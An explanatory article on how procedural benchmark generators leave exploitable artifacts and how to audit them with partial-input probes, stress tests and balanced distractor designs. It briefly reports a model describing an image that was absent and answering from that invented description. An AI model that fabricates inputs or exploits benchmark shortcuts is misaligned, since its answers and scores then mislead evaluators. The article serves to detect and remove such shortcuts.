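# Exploitable patterns left by procedural benchmark generators: how to find them and how to remove them

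## How a benchmark generator leaves patterns that models can exploit

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. A procedural benchmark generator, or generator, is a program that produces such questions and their correct answers. It fills in the slots of templates, which are fixed patterns, and each filled template is called an instance. Researchers use generators to test skills such as logic, arithmetic, causal reasoning and image understanding.

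One program makes all the items by the same rules, so the items share regularities. An artifact is a regularity that comes from the way the items were made and helps predict the answer. A shortcut is a rule that uses an artifact to get answers right without the skill being tested.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a generated benchmark of questions about images, illustrates the danger with the story of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Similarly, a model can answer "snow" to "What covers the ground?" without using the image if people mostly ask that question about pictures of snow. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained a simple statistical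 classifier on the single words and word pairs in each question. It predicted the answers well above chance on several of the benchmarks, although it was too simple to do causal or legal reasoning. They also tested whether language models rely on the same words, but called that evidence inconclusive.

### From a hidden structure to a finished item

Take an invented generator that tests bookkeeping with puzzles about a warehouse. It makes an item in five steps:

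1. It samples a hidden structure: an opening stock of crates and a list of deliveries and removals.
2. It computes the answer by running through the list.
3. It fills a template, such as "A warehouse holds [number] crates. On [day] a lorry [brings or takes] [number]. How many crates are there on Friday?"
4. It adds distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice item, perhaps by skipping one movement or by shifting the right answer a little.
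5. It discards invalid items, such as those where the stock drops below zero or two options coincide.

Real generators differ in whether they produce the problem or the answer first, and some do both. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place according to fixed rules. One task asks how many different arrangements of tokens a net can reach within a given number of moves. The generator grows a random net, and a solver then computes the count. Another task asks whether a net can ever get stuck. Here the generator starts from the answer. It builds a structure that guarantees a yes or a no, then adds paths and cycles that don't change the answer. It shuffles the labels before writing the net out as text, because otherwise a model could tell from the numbering which parts came first. The generators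 in *MindTopo* (2026), a spatial reasoning benchmark, sample a state, render it as a picture, derive the answer from the state and, depending on the task, reject states that are ambiguous or have no solution.

### Why new items do not settle the matter

People turned to generators because published test questions end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. A generator can produce a new test set whenever one is needed, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the items before (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*). This protection is lost once a generated set becomes a fixed public file. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the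 test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles.

A model can't recall an instance it has never seen, but it can still learn what all the generator's instances have in common. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with puzzles that list some facts and if-then rules and ask whether a given statement follows. The paper uses two generators that cover exactly the same space of puzzles. The first samples facts and rules and then computes the answer, while the second decides which statements are true and then samples rules that agree. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the output of one generator at a time. On new puzzles from the generator it had trained on, BERT was right at least 95% of the time at every depth of reasoning. When the model trained on the first generator was tested on puzzles from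 the second that needed six steps, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give about 50%.

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, and Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT has enough capacity to represent a correct procedure. The drop therefore came from something BERT had learned about the sampler.

Larger models show a related effect. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark generated from logic trees by a program and a language model. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, about as high as on the copied half, while accuracy on detective puzzles from a different source stayed near 28%. Recall of particular items cannot explain the gain. The model may have picked up artifacts, or it may have acquired a real but narrow skill at this sort of mystery. The result on the other puzzles does little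 to show which, because the model was already close to chance on them before fine-tuning.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this problem distributional contamination, meaning that new items are built from old templates. It lists regeneration from a published generator as one remedy, but that seems too optimistic. Regeneration replaces the items but keeps the sampler, so it would have changed nothing in the experiment with BERT. A harder test is a template holdout, in which some templates appear only in the test set, but this still leaves any regularity shared by all the templates.

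Developers can also expose models to a generator's output deliberately. *REASONING GYM* (2025) offers more than a hundred generated tasks for training models by reinforcement learning, and *Frontier Learning* (2026) keeps drawing new problems from a generator as the model improves. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated collections as worked examples for a model to imitate. A developer can therefore train heavily on a generator in good faith without using any test items.

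### Where the regularities enter

Koussios and colleagues concede that their benchmark, like any produced by a generator, has a particular distribution of items, which a model could in principle learn instead of doing the task. Several parts of the generator shape that distribution.

Answer sampling is the most obvious source of patterns. Suppose the warehouse generator draws two numbers from 1 to 10 and asks for their sum. Ten of the hundred possible draws give 11 and only one gives 2, so 11 is a head answer (frequent within its group of similar questions) and 2 is a tail answer (rare within that group). Such an imbalance can arise without anyone choosing it. In the puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so "true" becomes more common as the list of rules grows. Among structure-first puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% have the answer "true".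 The number of rules also predicted the answer in the answer-first puzzles, though with a somewhat different curve, so starting from the answer did not remove the pattern.

Distractors also introduce patterns. If the warehouse generator offers the right number, one smaller number, one larger number and "none of these", the right answer is usually the middle number. Shuffling the options does not remove this pattern, because it depends on their values rather than their order.

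The wording of a question can also reveal information about its answer. If the template "How many crates are left?" is used only for puzzles in which more crates go out than come in, a model can rule out every option larger than the opening stock. This is a question-conditional bias, an uneven distribution of answers once the wording or type of the question is known. It can exist even when the answers are balanced overall. For example, a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers is still easy to game if the answer is nearly always yes for questions containing "still" and no for questions containing "already". Clarke and colleagues traced patterns of this general kind to the templates of CLadder, a generator of causal reasoning questions.

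Validity filters are easier to overlook because they are meant to protect quality. The warehouse generator discards puzzles in which the stock drops below zero. Long puzzles with many removals are the most likely to be discarded, so the remaining long puzzles tend to end with a large stock, and the length of the text predicts the size of the answer.

Some Sudoku generators have a bias that can be calculated exactly. A Sudoku is minimal if removing any clue would allow a second solution. *Unbiased Statistics of a CSP* (2011) gives a simple unbiased way to produce one: take a full grid, delete each cell with probability one half, and keep the result if it is minimal. This almost never works, so practical programs often delete clues one by one instead. *Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles* (2013) calculates the resulting skew for a version that starts over whenever a deletion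 allows a second solution. A given minimal puzzle with n + 1 clues turns up (n + 1)/(81 − n) times as often as a given one with n clues. For n = 25 that is 26/56, or a little under half. Ordinary programs, which restore the clue and try another deletion instead of starting over, favour puzzles with few clues even more strongly. The number of clues does not reveal the solution, so this skew alone does not give models a shortcut, but it changes which puzzles a score averages over.

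A generator can also use rejection sampling, which discards some candidates so that those kept follow a chosen distribution, such as equal numbers of each answer. A validity filter isn't designed to produce a particular distribution, so whoever adds one has to check afterwards how it affected the balance of answers.

Finally, the released sample can contain patterns even if the generator is flawless. If fifty different words each occur in twelve yes-or-no questions, about three or four of those words will occur with nine or more yes answers by luck alone. Such a pattern exists only in that file, so a model can exploit it only after seeing some of the file's answers. The problem is worse when many questions share one hidden structure. If fifty questions concern the same well-stocked warehouse, a model can learn from some of them that the warehouse's name predicts a large number, and use this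 to answer the rest.

### The best score from part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that is denied information the task should require. If it scores above chance, the remaining information gives answers away. For questions about images the usual version is a blind model, which sees the text and not the image. How well could any such model do? Write Z for the part of the item that stays visible, z for one particular content of that part, and a for an answer. The best possible score is

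S(Z) = Σ P(z) · max P(a | z),

where the sum runs over all values of z and the maximum over all answers a. In words, it is the average, over items, of the probability of the likeliest answer given the visible part.

In the earlier example, the options are three numbers and "none of these". If the middle number is correct in 60% of items and nothing else about the options helps predict the answer, then the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6 for every set of options. A guesser who sees only the options therefore scores 60%, compared with 25% by chance.

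If other visible features also help predict the answer, 60% is only a lower bound on the best score a guesser can reach. Suppose the three numbers are evenly spaced in half of the items, and the middle one is right in 90% of those. In the other half, the middle number is right 30% of the time and the largest 50%. The middle number is still correct in 60% of all items, but a guesser who picks the largest number when the spacing is uneven scores 70%, the average of 90 and 50. Using more of the visible input can never lower the best possible score, and weak cues can combine into strong ones. Among the structure-first puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, 90.8% of those with fifteen facts are true. The share rises to 97.5% when the average rule length also falls within a narrow band, and to 99.1% when the puzzles also have exactly 58 rules.

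The formula also applies to scores below chance. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. After the distractors were rewritten, a model that saw only the options scored 16.8%. Ovcharov counts that as exploitable too, and it is, but only slightly. A guesser who avoids the model's pick and chooses at random among the other three options is right 27.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

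In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. Estimating them by counting answers in the test set fails when every question text is unique, because each text then appears to predict its answer perfectly. Training a baseline on some items and scoring it on others avoids this problem, but the result is only a lower bound on what a better baseline might find. Koussios and colleagues fitted simple linear models to counts of places, arrows and tokens in their nets, and the largest gain over a trivial guess was 4 percentage points. This makes a shortcut through those counts unlikely. It doesn't rule out a shortcut through the pattern of connections, and they don't claim it does.

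### Patterns in the test and knowledge from elsewhere

A model can also answer without the necessary input by using general knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from using patterns specific to the benchmark. For example, a model can answer a question about the height of a refrigerator in a video from the usual size of refrigerators. But general knowledge doesn't tell it that the answer to more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a template-based video benchmark, is "2". It has to learn that from the benchmark or from other output of the same generator.

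MMMU's questions call for specialist knowledge as well as an image, and models that answer them without the image rely mostly on that knowledge rather than on patterns in the benchmark. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. But when Brown and colleagues trained a smaller text-only model on part of the test set and scored it on the rest, it did no better than before training by their main measure. Results on the judges' examination look similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right option 38.3% of the time with the question hidden, while always picking the longest option scores only 27.8%. Ovcharov's explanation is that the correct option tends to read like real law.

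An answer can be likely because of the generator or because of how the world is. The formula for the best score treats these cases the same way, but they need different repairs. Rebalancing the answers can remove a statistical pattern, but refrigerators will still be about the same height. To keep models from using that knowledge, a designer has to choose objects whose size varies or invent new ones. Abstract generators have an advantage here, because there is little to know in advance about a random Petri net with shuffled labels. The advantage shrinks once a generator is public, because its output can then enter the pretraining data and a model may learn the generator's statistics before the test.

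## Testing a benchmark with part of the input withheld

Partial-input baselines became well known through research on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothesis-only model never sees the premise, so it should do no better than always giving the most common label. Work on questions about images, including the paper that introduced CLEVR, had already used blind models, which see the question but not the image, for the same purpose.

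To build SNLI, a large inference dataset, paid workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis per label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Because of the workers' writing habits, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" were signs of a contradiction, and longer hypotheses tended to be ones that the premise neither implied nor contradicted.

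Templates can leave equally strong cues. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six. One of these, SPR, has sentence pairs made by filling templates with existing annotations. The model scored 86.6% on SPR, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system, which saw both sentences. On DPR, which was also produced automatically, the model did no better than guessing the most common label. DPR's generator makes a true and a false hypothesis from the same original sentence, so most words occur equally often with both labels, which probably helps prevent such cues.

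### The steps of an audit

1. Decide which information the task should require.
2. Withhold it from every item and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Work out the scores for random guessing and for always giving the most frequent answer.
4. Train a probe, a model whose only purpose is to find patterns, on some of the reduced items.
5. Score the probe on reduced items it did not train on.
6. Repeat the comparison for each type of question.

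The main points in this list come from Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They train a probe from scratch on the reduced items. A model trained on complete items may fail when half of its input is removed simply because the reduced items are unlike its training data.

Withholding different parts of the input exposes different artifacts. In the warehouse puzzles, hiding the deliveries and removals tests whether the opening stock, the wording and the options together give the answer away. Hiding everything except the options tests whether the distractors alone do. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several omissions on six sets of medical questions with images. Across thirteen model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. They also trained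 a guesser on the options and details such as the item's source dataset. It scored 57.8% on one of the six sets, where chance was 20%.

Wang and colleagues point out that the same clue can be a shortcut in one item and part of the task in another. A chest tube in an X-ray may reveal the diagnosis, or it may be what the question asks about. The designer has to decide which it is before running the test, because the probe's score is the same in both cases.

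### Choosing the score to beat

Random guessing is often too weak a baseline. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VSI-Bench, therefore also reported the score from always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. In *ViSTR-Bench* (2026), a set of two-option questions about moving scenes, random guessing scores 50% and the most frequent answers score 57.9%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.0%, which is above random guessing but below the second baseline, so its score is not evidence of skill. On one question type, the most frequent answer is right 83.9% of the time, only 3.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's score of 87.5%.

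Many benchmarks give partial credit for numerical answers, so the best constant guess may not be the most frequent answer. VSI-Bench checks each answer against ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the fraction of tolerances met. If an object is 100 cm long, an answer of 88 cm is off by 12% and scores 0.8. If 40% of objects are 90 cm long, 30% are 100 cm and 30% are 110 cm, always answering 90 scores 85%, while always answering 100 scores 89%. A designer should search for the best constant guess under the benchmark's own scoring rule.

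With a generator, the designer can sometimes calculate the best possible blind score in advance. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) asked models to read the scale in videos of a droplet falling past a ruler. They relabelled the ruler to show one of three scales, each equally often and independently of everything else in the clip. The three values were far enough apart that no single guess could count as right for two of them. A model that ignores the ruler therefore cannot average more than one third. In general, when the visible part of the input is independent of the answer, S(Z), the best score achievable from that part, equals the share of the most common answer. If a designer intended that independence and a probe clearly beats the calculated score, the sampling has a flaw.

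### Choosing a probe and reading its score by question type

Always giving the most frequent answer reveals only the crudest imbalance in a benchmark, and even a very simple probe can reveal much more. EmbodiedQA is a template-generated benchmark in which an agent moves through a simulated house to answer questions such as "What color is the car?" *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested a probe that finds the same question in the training set, or the most similar one, and gives that question's most common answer. This lookup scored 48.5%, compared with 17.2% for always giving the overall most frequent answer. The lookup also beat every published system that explored the house, except when the agent started very close to the object.

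The lookup worked partly because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, attached to other houses. The benchmark's creators had tried to prevent this kind of guessing by removing questions whose answers were too predictable, meaning those with a normalised entropy below 0.5. Normalised entropy is 0 when the answer is always the same and 1 when all answers are equally likely. The threshold is lenient, because a question with two possible answers in a ratio of 85 to 15 has a normalised entropy of about 0.61 and is kept, even though always guessing the more common answer is right 85% of the time.

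A breakdown by question type shows where the patterns are. In the same study, a probe that averages the words of the question scored 53.3% on colours and 51.7% on locations but only 9.1% on questions about what is above, below or next to an object. This third type may still contain artifacts. It made up only 2.4% of the training questions, so the probe had little to learn from, and the answers to these questions were also more varied. A designer who controls the generator can avoid this ambiguity by producing as many training questions of the rare types as of the common ones.

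### How much of a score is luck

A probe that has learned nothing will still land above chance about half the time. Suppose it guesses on 1,000 items with four options each. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the score, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1000) ≈ 0.0137,

or about 1.4 percentage points. A score of 28% is then about 2.2 standard errors above 25%. A pure guesser does that well only once or twice in a hundred tries, so 28% is fairly good evidence of a pattern.

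The evidence is weaker within a single question type. If the 1,000 items divide evenly into ten types, the standard error for each type is 4.3 points. Even with no patterns anywhere, there is about a one-in-four chance that accuracy on at least one type will be more than two standard errors above 25%. Anyone who has the generator can easily check a suspicious type by producing a few thousand new items of that type and testing again.

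This calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Generated items often are not, because many questions may concern one scene. Suppose the 1,000 items come in groups of ten and the probe's successes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, the standard error rises to 2.3 points, and 28% is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. Khanbayov and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would have to be for 243 answers about 27 clips to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats the blind limit of 33.3%. The minimum true accuracy was 41.1% if the answers were independent, but between 46.8% and 50.9% after allowing for the grouping. Repeatedly sampling a model's answer to the same item causes the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that the correct standard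 error can then be more than three times the usual one.

A pattern can also be real and too small to matter. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared benchmarks with different numbers of options by means of Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

An accuracy of 28% on balanced four-option items gives a κ of 0.04. The benchmarks that Pacchiardi and colleagues highlighted as predictable had κ values above 0.2, which is equivalent to an accuracy above 40% on balanced four-option items or 60% on balanced two-option items.

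### Why the probe needs training

Many designers run a simpler check, in which they give an existing model the questions without the images and look at its score. The score on this untrained blind test can be low for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, removed the images from MMStar, whose creators had selected questions that need the image. One model failed to give a readable choice on 1.1% of the items and another on 67.5%. The second model's blind score therefore reflects how often it answers more than it reflects the quality of MMStar.

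The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model scores when part of the input is withheld. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. When the prompt didn't mention the missing image, the model often described one anyway and answered from that description. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the researchers told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They think the model draws on hidden patterns in the first case and reasons more cautiously in the second. They did not test this explanation directly, but the drop shows that asking a model to guess without the image can underestimate how exploitable a benchmark is.

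The larger problem is that a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark has had no chance to learn its patterns. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it outscored all the leading image-reading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Testing the model without this training could not have shown how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

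Brown and colleagues built their Test-set Stress-Test to measure this. Most benchmarks come without training data, so the researchers train the probe on the test set, using five-fold cross-validation. They divide the questions at random into five parts, or folds, train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions and answers of four folds, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They then subtract the model's zero-shot score, its score before training, to see how much it learned from the benchmark. The five rounds take about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one high-end graphics processor.

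| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, are the ones built from templates. An untrained Qwen2-7B scores 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so they would look equally safe in a blind test without training. Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

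Unlike an ordinary model, the probe learns from test-set answers, but a developer can get much the same information from the generator. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The model had never seen the test set, and it improved nearly as much without the video as with it. A large gain in the stress test is still only a warning about what a model could exploit. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical images, points out that a high partial-input score does not show that a given model uses the leaked information.

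### The patterns behind the gains

Some of the gain on VSI-Bench comes from simple imbalances in the answers, such as the many counting questions whose answer is "2". A most-frequent-answer baseline also captures these imbalances, and it scores 34.0, roughly halfway between the probe's scores before and after training. This suggests that about half of the gain requires finer patterns, though the comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ slightly.

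These patterns link answers to particular words in the question. CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. A model can do well on these questions by learning which objects are usually closer. VSI-Bench asks in which order objects appear in a video, and some objects tend to come early and others late. The wording of its room-size questions reveals little about the answer, but the sizes are close enough together that guessing a typical value can earn partial credit.

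To see which cues matter, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on hand-written features such as the object a question mentions and the average answer for that object in the training folds. On questions about the size of an object, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. A single feature, the average size of that kind of object, accounted for almost all of its decisions. This average is nearly always a good answer for dishwashers, which average 90.4 cm in VSI-Bench with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, but a poor one for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

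It makes sense to run both the forest and the language model. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and a designer can see which features it used. But it can find only patterns that someone thought to describe as features, and each benchmark needs its own set. The language model doesn't need these features, though its answers come without explanations.

### Answers that leak into the probe

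Hand-made features can create a false alarm if they contain the answer. In the warehouse puzzles, the probe can legitimately use the average answer in training puzzles about the same warehouse, because it can compute that average without knowing the current puzzle's answer. It should not use how common the current puzzle's correct answer is in the training puzzles, because computing that requires the correct answer. Brown and colleagues list several features of this kind in their own code, such as how often the correct answer went with a given pair of objects, and exclude them from their reported scores.

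They also give a simple check, which is to shuffle the answers of the held-out items, recompute all the features for those items, and compare the values before and after. If any value has changed, the feature depends on answers that the probe should not have. Shuffling can miss a feature such as the average answer over the whole file, which uses the held-out answers but doesn't change when they are reordered. Replacing the held-out answers with random values catches this kind of leak too.

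Random folds can also leak answers, because VSI-Bench has many questions about each video. A probe may train on a question that reveals that the sofa appears before the lamp in a video, then be tested on another question about the order of objects in the same video. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about one scene in the same fold, the forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of order-of-appearance questions. The forest lost almost half of its lead over the most-frequent-answer baseline of 34.0. The language model's gain barely changed, falling from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

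Both kinds of folds are useful. The grouped-fold score estimates what a model could learn from other output of the same generator, which is the realistic risk before a test set leaks. The random-fold score also includes what the model could learn if some of the test answers became public. A designer who reports only the random-fold score will tend to blame the generator for patterns that exist only among items sharing a scene.

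### How much depends on the probe

On some benchmarks, the choice of probe makes little difference. Three groups trained different hypothesis-only models on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier reached 67.0% accuracy, Poliak and colleagues' neural network 69.0%, and Feng and colleagues' version of BERT 70.1%. Most of the cues in SNLI are individual words, which any of these models can find.

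The stress test is less stable. On CV-Bench, many of Qwen2-7B's answers before training began with a word instead of the required letter. Brown and colleagues gave such answers the score of a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4, but the extra points would have reflected learning the answer format. The gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points when the experiment was repeated with other random choices. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 when measured by the probability given to the correct answer and +5.4 when measured by ordinary accuracy. The broad contrast between VSI-Bench and MMMU remains under these changes, but a difference of a few points between two benchmarks means little.

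Probes differ even more on individual questions. Brown and colleagues selected the 200 VSI-Bench questions that ranked as most exploitable with the language model and the 1,000 that ranked as most exploitable with the forest. Only 68 questions were in both groups, partly because the researchers ranked the first group by gain over zero-shot and the second by the score itself. Still, a designer who prunes a benchmark, as Brown and colleagues did to produce VSI-Bench-Debiased, would remove quite different questions depending on the probe.

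Judging single questions by untrained blind runs is also risky. Degtiarev and colleagues tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions meant to require images. On each of 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. When the researchers shuffled the blind results among the questions, 17.0% still matched by chance. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26.

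### Artifacts that involve the withheld part

A probe may score at chance because it is too weak or had too little training data. Feng and colleagues found that even the best probe would miss some artifacts, because they appear only when a model sees both parts of the input.

Imagine a generator that asks whether a picture contains a cube. It uses two wordings and two levels of lighting, and because of a bug they determine the answer:

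| | Bright picture | Dim picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a cube?" | yes | no |
| "Can you see a cube?" | no | yes |

If the four combinations are equally common, the answer is "yes" half the time for each wording and for each level of lighting. A model given only the question or only the picture can't do better than 50%. A model given both can score 100% by using the wording and the brightness, without checking for a cube. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI on this principle, adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis so that the two words together determined the label but neither did so alone.

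They then looked for such artifacts in the original SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which closed 15% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The noun alone does not contradict the hypothesis, but children in similar training items were smiling at a camera, and the model correctly chose "contradiction". The task asks for a comparison of two sentences, which the model did not make, though its guess is arguably reasonable because people tend to smile for cameras. A hypothesis-only test would have missed this artifact.

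A designer can extend an audit the same way, by withholding the picture and then giving back a few facts about it that should be useless for answering, such as its brightness, its file size or the number of objects. For text puzzles, one such fact is the number of sentences. In the logic puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, the number of rules helped predict the answer. The probe must be able to combine these facts with the question. A linear classifier that adds up evidence from wording and brightness separately would still score 50% on the cube questions, whereas one with a feature for each combination of the two would score 100%. No designer can try every combination, so a clean result applies only to the parts of the input and the combinations that the probe could use.

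## Answer choices in generated Raven-style matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test that psychologists have used since the 1930s. Each item shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The figures follow hidden rules. For example, each row may contain one small, one medium and one large figure, while the colour gets darker from left to right. The test-taker works out the rules and picks the missing figure from several options, usually eight in the generated versions. With eight options, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

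Raven-style matrices suit procedural generation because a program can sample the rules, draw a grid that obeys them and compute the missing figure. It then has to produce seven distractors. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset, makes each distractor by changing one attribute of the correct answer, such as its shape, size or colour. These distractors are hard to dismiss because each is wrong in only one respect, but this method also makes the correct answer the option most like the others, so a model can find it without using the grid.

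### The majority-vote shortcut

Suppose the correct answer is a medium black triangle. Three distractors change its shape, two change its size and two change its colour. The last column gives the total number of attribute differences between each option and the other seven.

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour | Total differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | triangle | medium | black | 7 |
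| Distractor | square | medium | black | 11 |
| Distractor | circle | medium | black | 11 |
| Distractor | pentagon | medium | black | 11 |
| Distractor | triangle | small | black | 12 |
| Distractor | triangle | large | black | 12 |
| Distractor | triangle | medium | grey | 12 |
| Distractor | triangle | medium | white | 12 |

Five of the eight options are triangles, six are medium and six are black. Taking the most common value of each attribute gives a medium black triangle, which is the correct answer. This method still works if the options are shuffled or if every figure is equally likely to be correct.

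The vote is hard to defeat with this kind of distractor. No two distractors can be identical, so each wrong shape appears only once. The vote on shape fails only if all seven distractors change the shape. A blind guesser then falls back to 12.5%, but a test-taker who works out the rule for shape can ignore the other rules.

Exam writers call this flaw convergence. *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), a manual for medical examiners, illustrates it with a question about the form in which local anaesthetics work best. Three of the five options have the drug acting from inside the nerve membrane and two from outside. Two options call it cationic, two uncharged and one anionic. Choosing the most common features leaves two candidates, the cationic and uncharged forms acting from inside. The guide breaks the tie with the fact that three of the five options involve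 an electric charge, which points to the cationic form, the correct answer. It attributes the flaw to writers starting from the correct answer and producing the distractors as variations on it, which is also how RAVEN's generator works.

Convergence seems to be rare in benchmarks that people wrote, although Billings and colleagues call it a frequent flaw. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against nineteen rules of item writing, and found convergence to be pervasive only in TruthfulQA. A generator, unlike a person, makes up wrong answers the same way every time, so the flaw affects the whole benchmark.

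Balepur and colleagues also argue that answering from the options alone is not always a fault. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model may infer that the question is about recycling and then answer it properly. They count a success as a shortcut only if the model fails to reconstruct the question. This argument doesn't apply to matrices. The eight options don't show how the figures in the grid are arranged, so if a model reliably beats the 12.5% expected from guessing when it sees only the options, the generator is at fault.

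### The attribute bisection tree

I-RAVEN, a corrected version of RAVEN, replaces the distractors with a set built by an attribute bisection tree. With the same correct answer, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Start with the medium black triangle.
2. Choose an attribute and an alternative value, such as square for the shape. Keep the triangle and add a copy that is a square, which makes two options.
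3. Choose a second attribute and value, such as large for the size. Add a large copy of both options, which makes four.
4. Choose a third, such as grey for the colour. Add a grey copy of all four, which makes eight.

The resulting eight options cover every combination of triangle or square, medium or large, and black or grey. Each value appears in four options, so choosing the most common value of each attribute doesn't single out an answer. Comparing whole figures doesn't help either, because each option differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two and from one in all three, for a total of 12 differences. If nothing else distinguishes the values, the best expected score without seeing the matrix is 12.5%.

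The set also tests all three rules. Working out the shape leaves four options, adding the size leaves two, and adding the colour leaves one.

The tree follows the NBME guide's remedy of balancing how often each term appears. NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from a body that certifies physician assistants, offers two other remedies, but neither works well in a generator. One is to repeat no terms at all, but if all eight figures have different shapes, the rule for shape is enough to find the answer. The other is to make the convergence point to a wrong option. If a generator did this in every item, a model could rule out that option and guess among the other seven, and it would be right 14.3% of the time.

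A generator could instead arrange the options so that the vote picks the correct answer in exactly one item out of eight, which would bring the blind score back to 12.5%. But if seven of the options are each one change away from the eighth, as in RAVEN, and the correct answer is one of the seven, it has a shape, size or colour that no other option has. One rule is then again enough to find it. The bisection tree avoids this problem.

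### What a balanced set can still reveal

The tree makes both values of an attribute appear equally often, but the choice of the alternative value can still give the answer away. Write p(a) for the probability that a is the correct value, and q(b | a) for the probability that the generator picks b as the alternative when a is correct. A guesser who sees a and b among the options should compare

p(a) · q(b | a) with p(b) · q(a | b).

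The pair reveals nothing only if these two products are equal.

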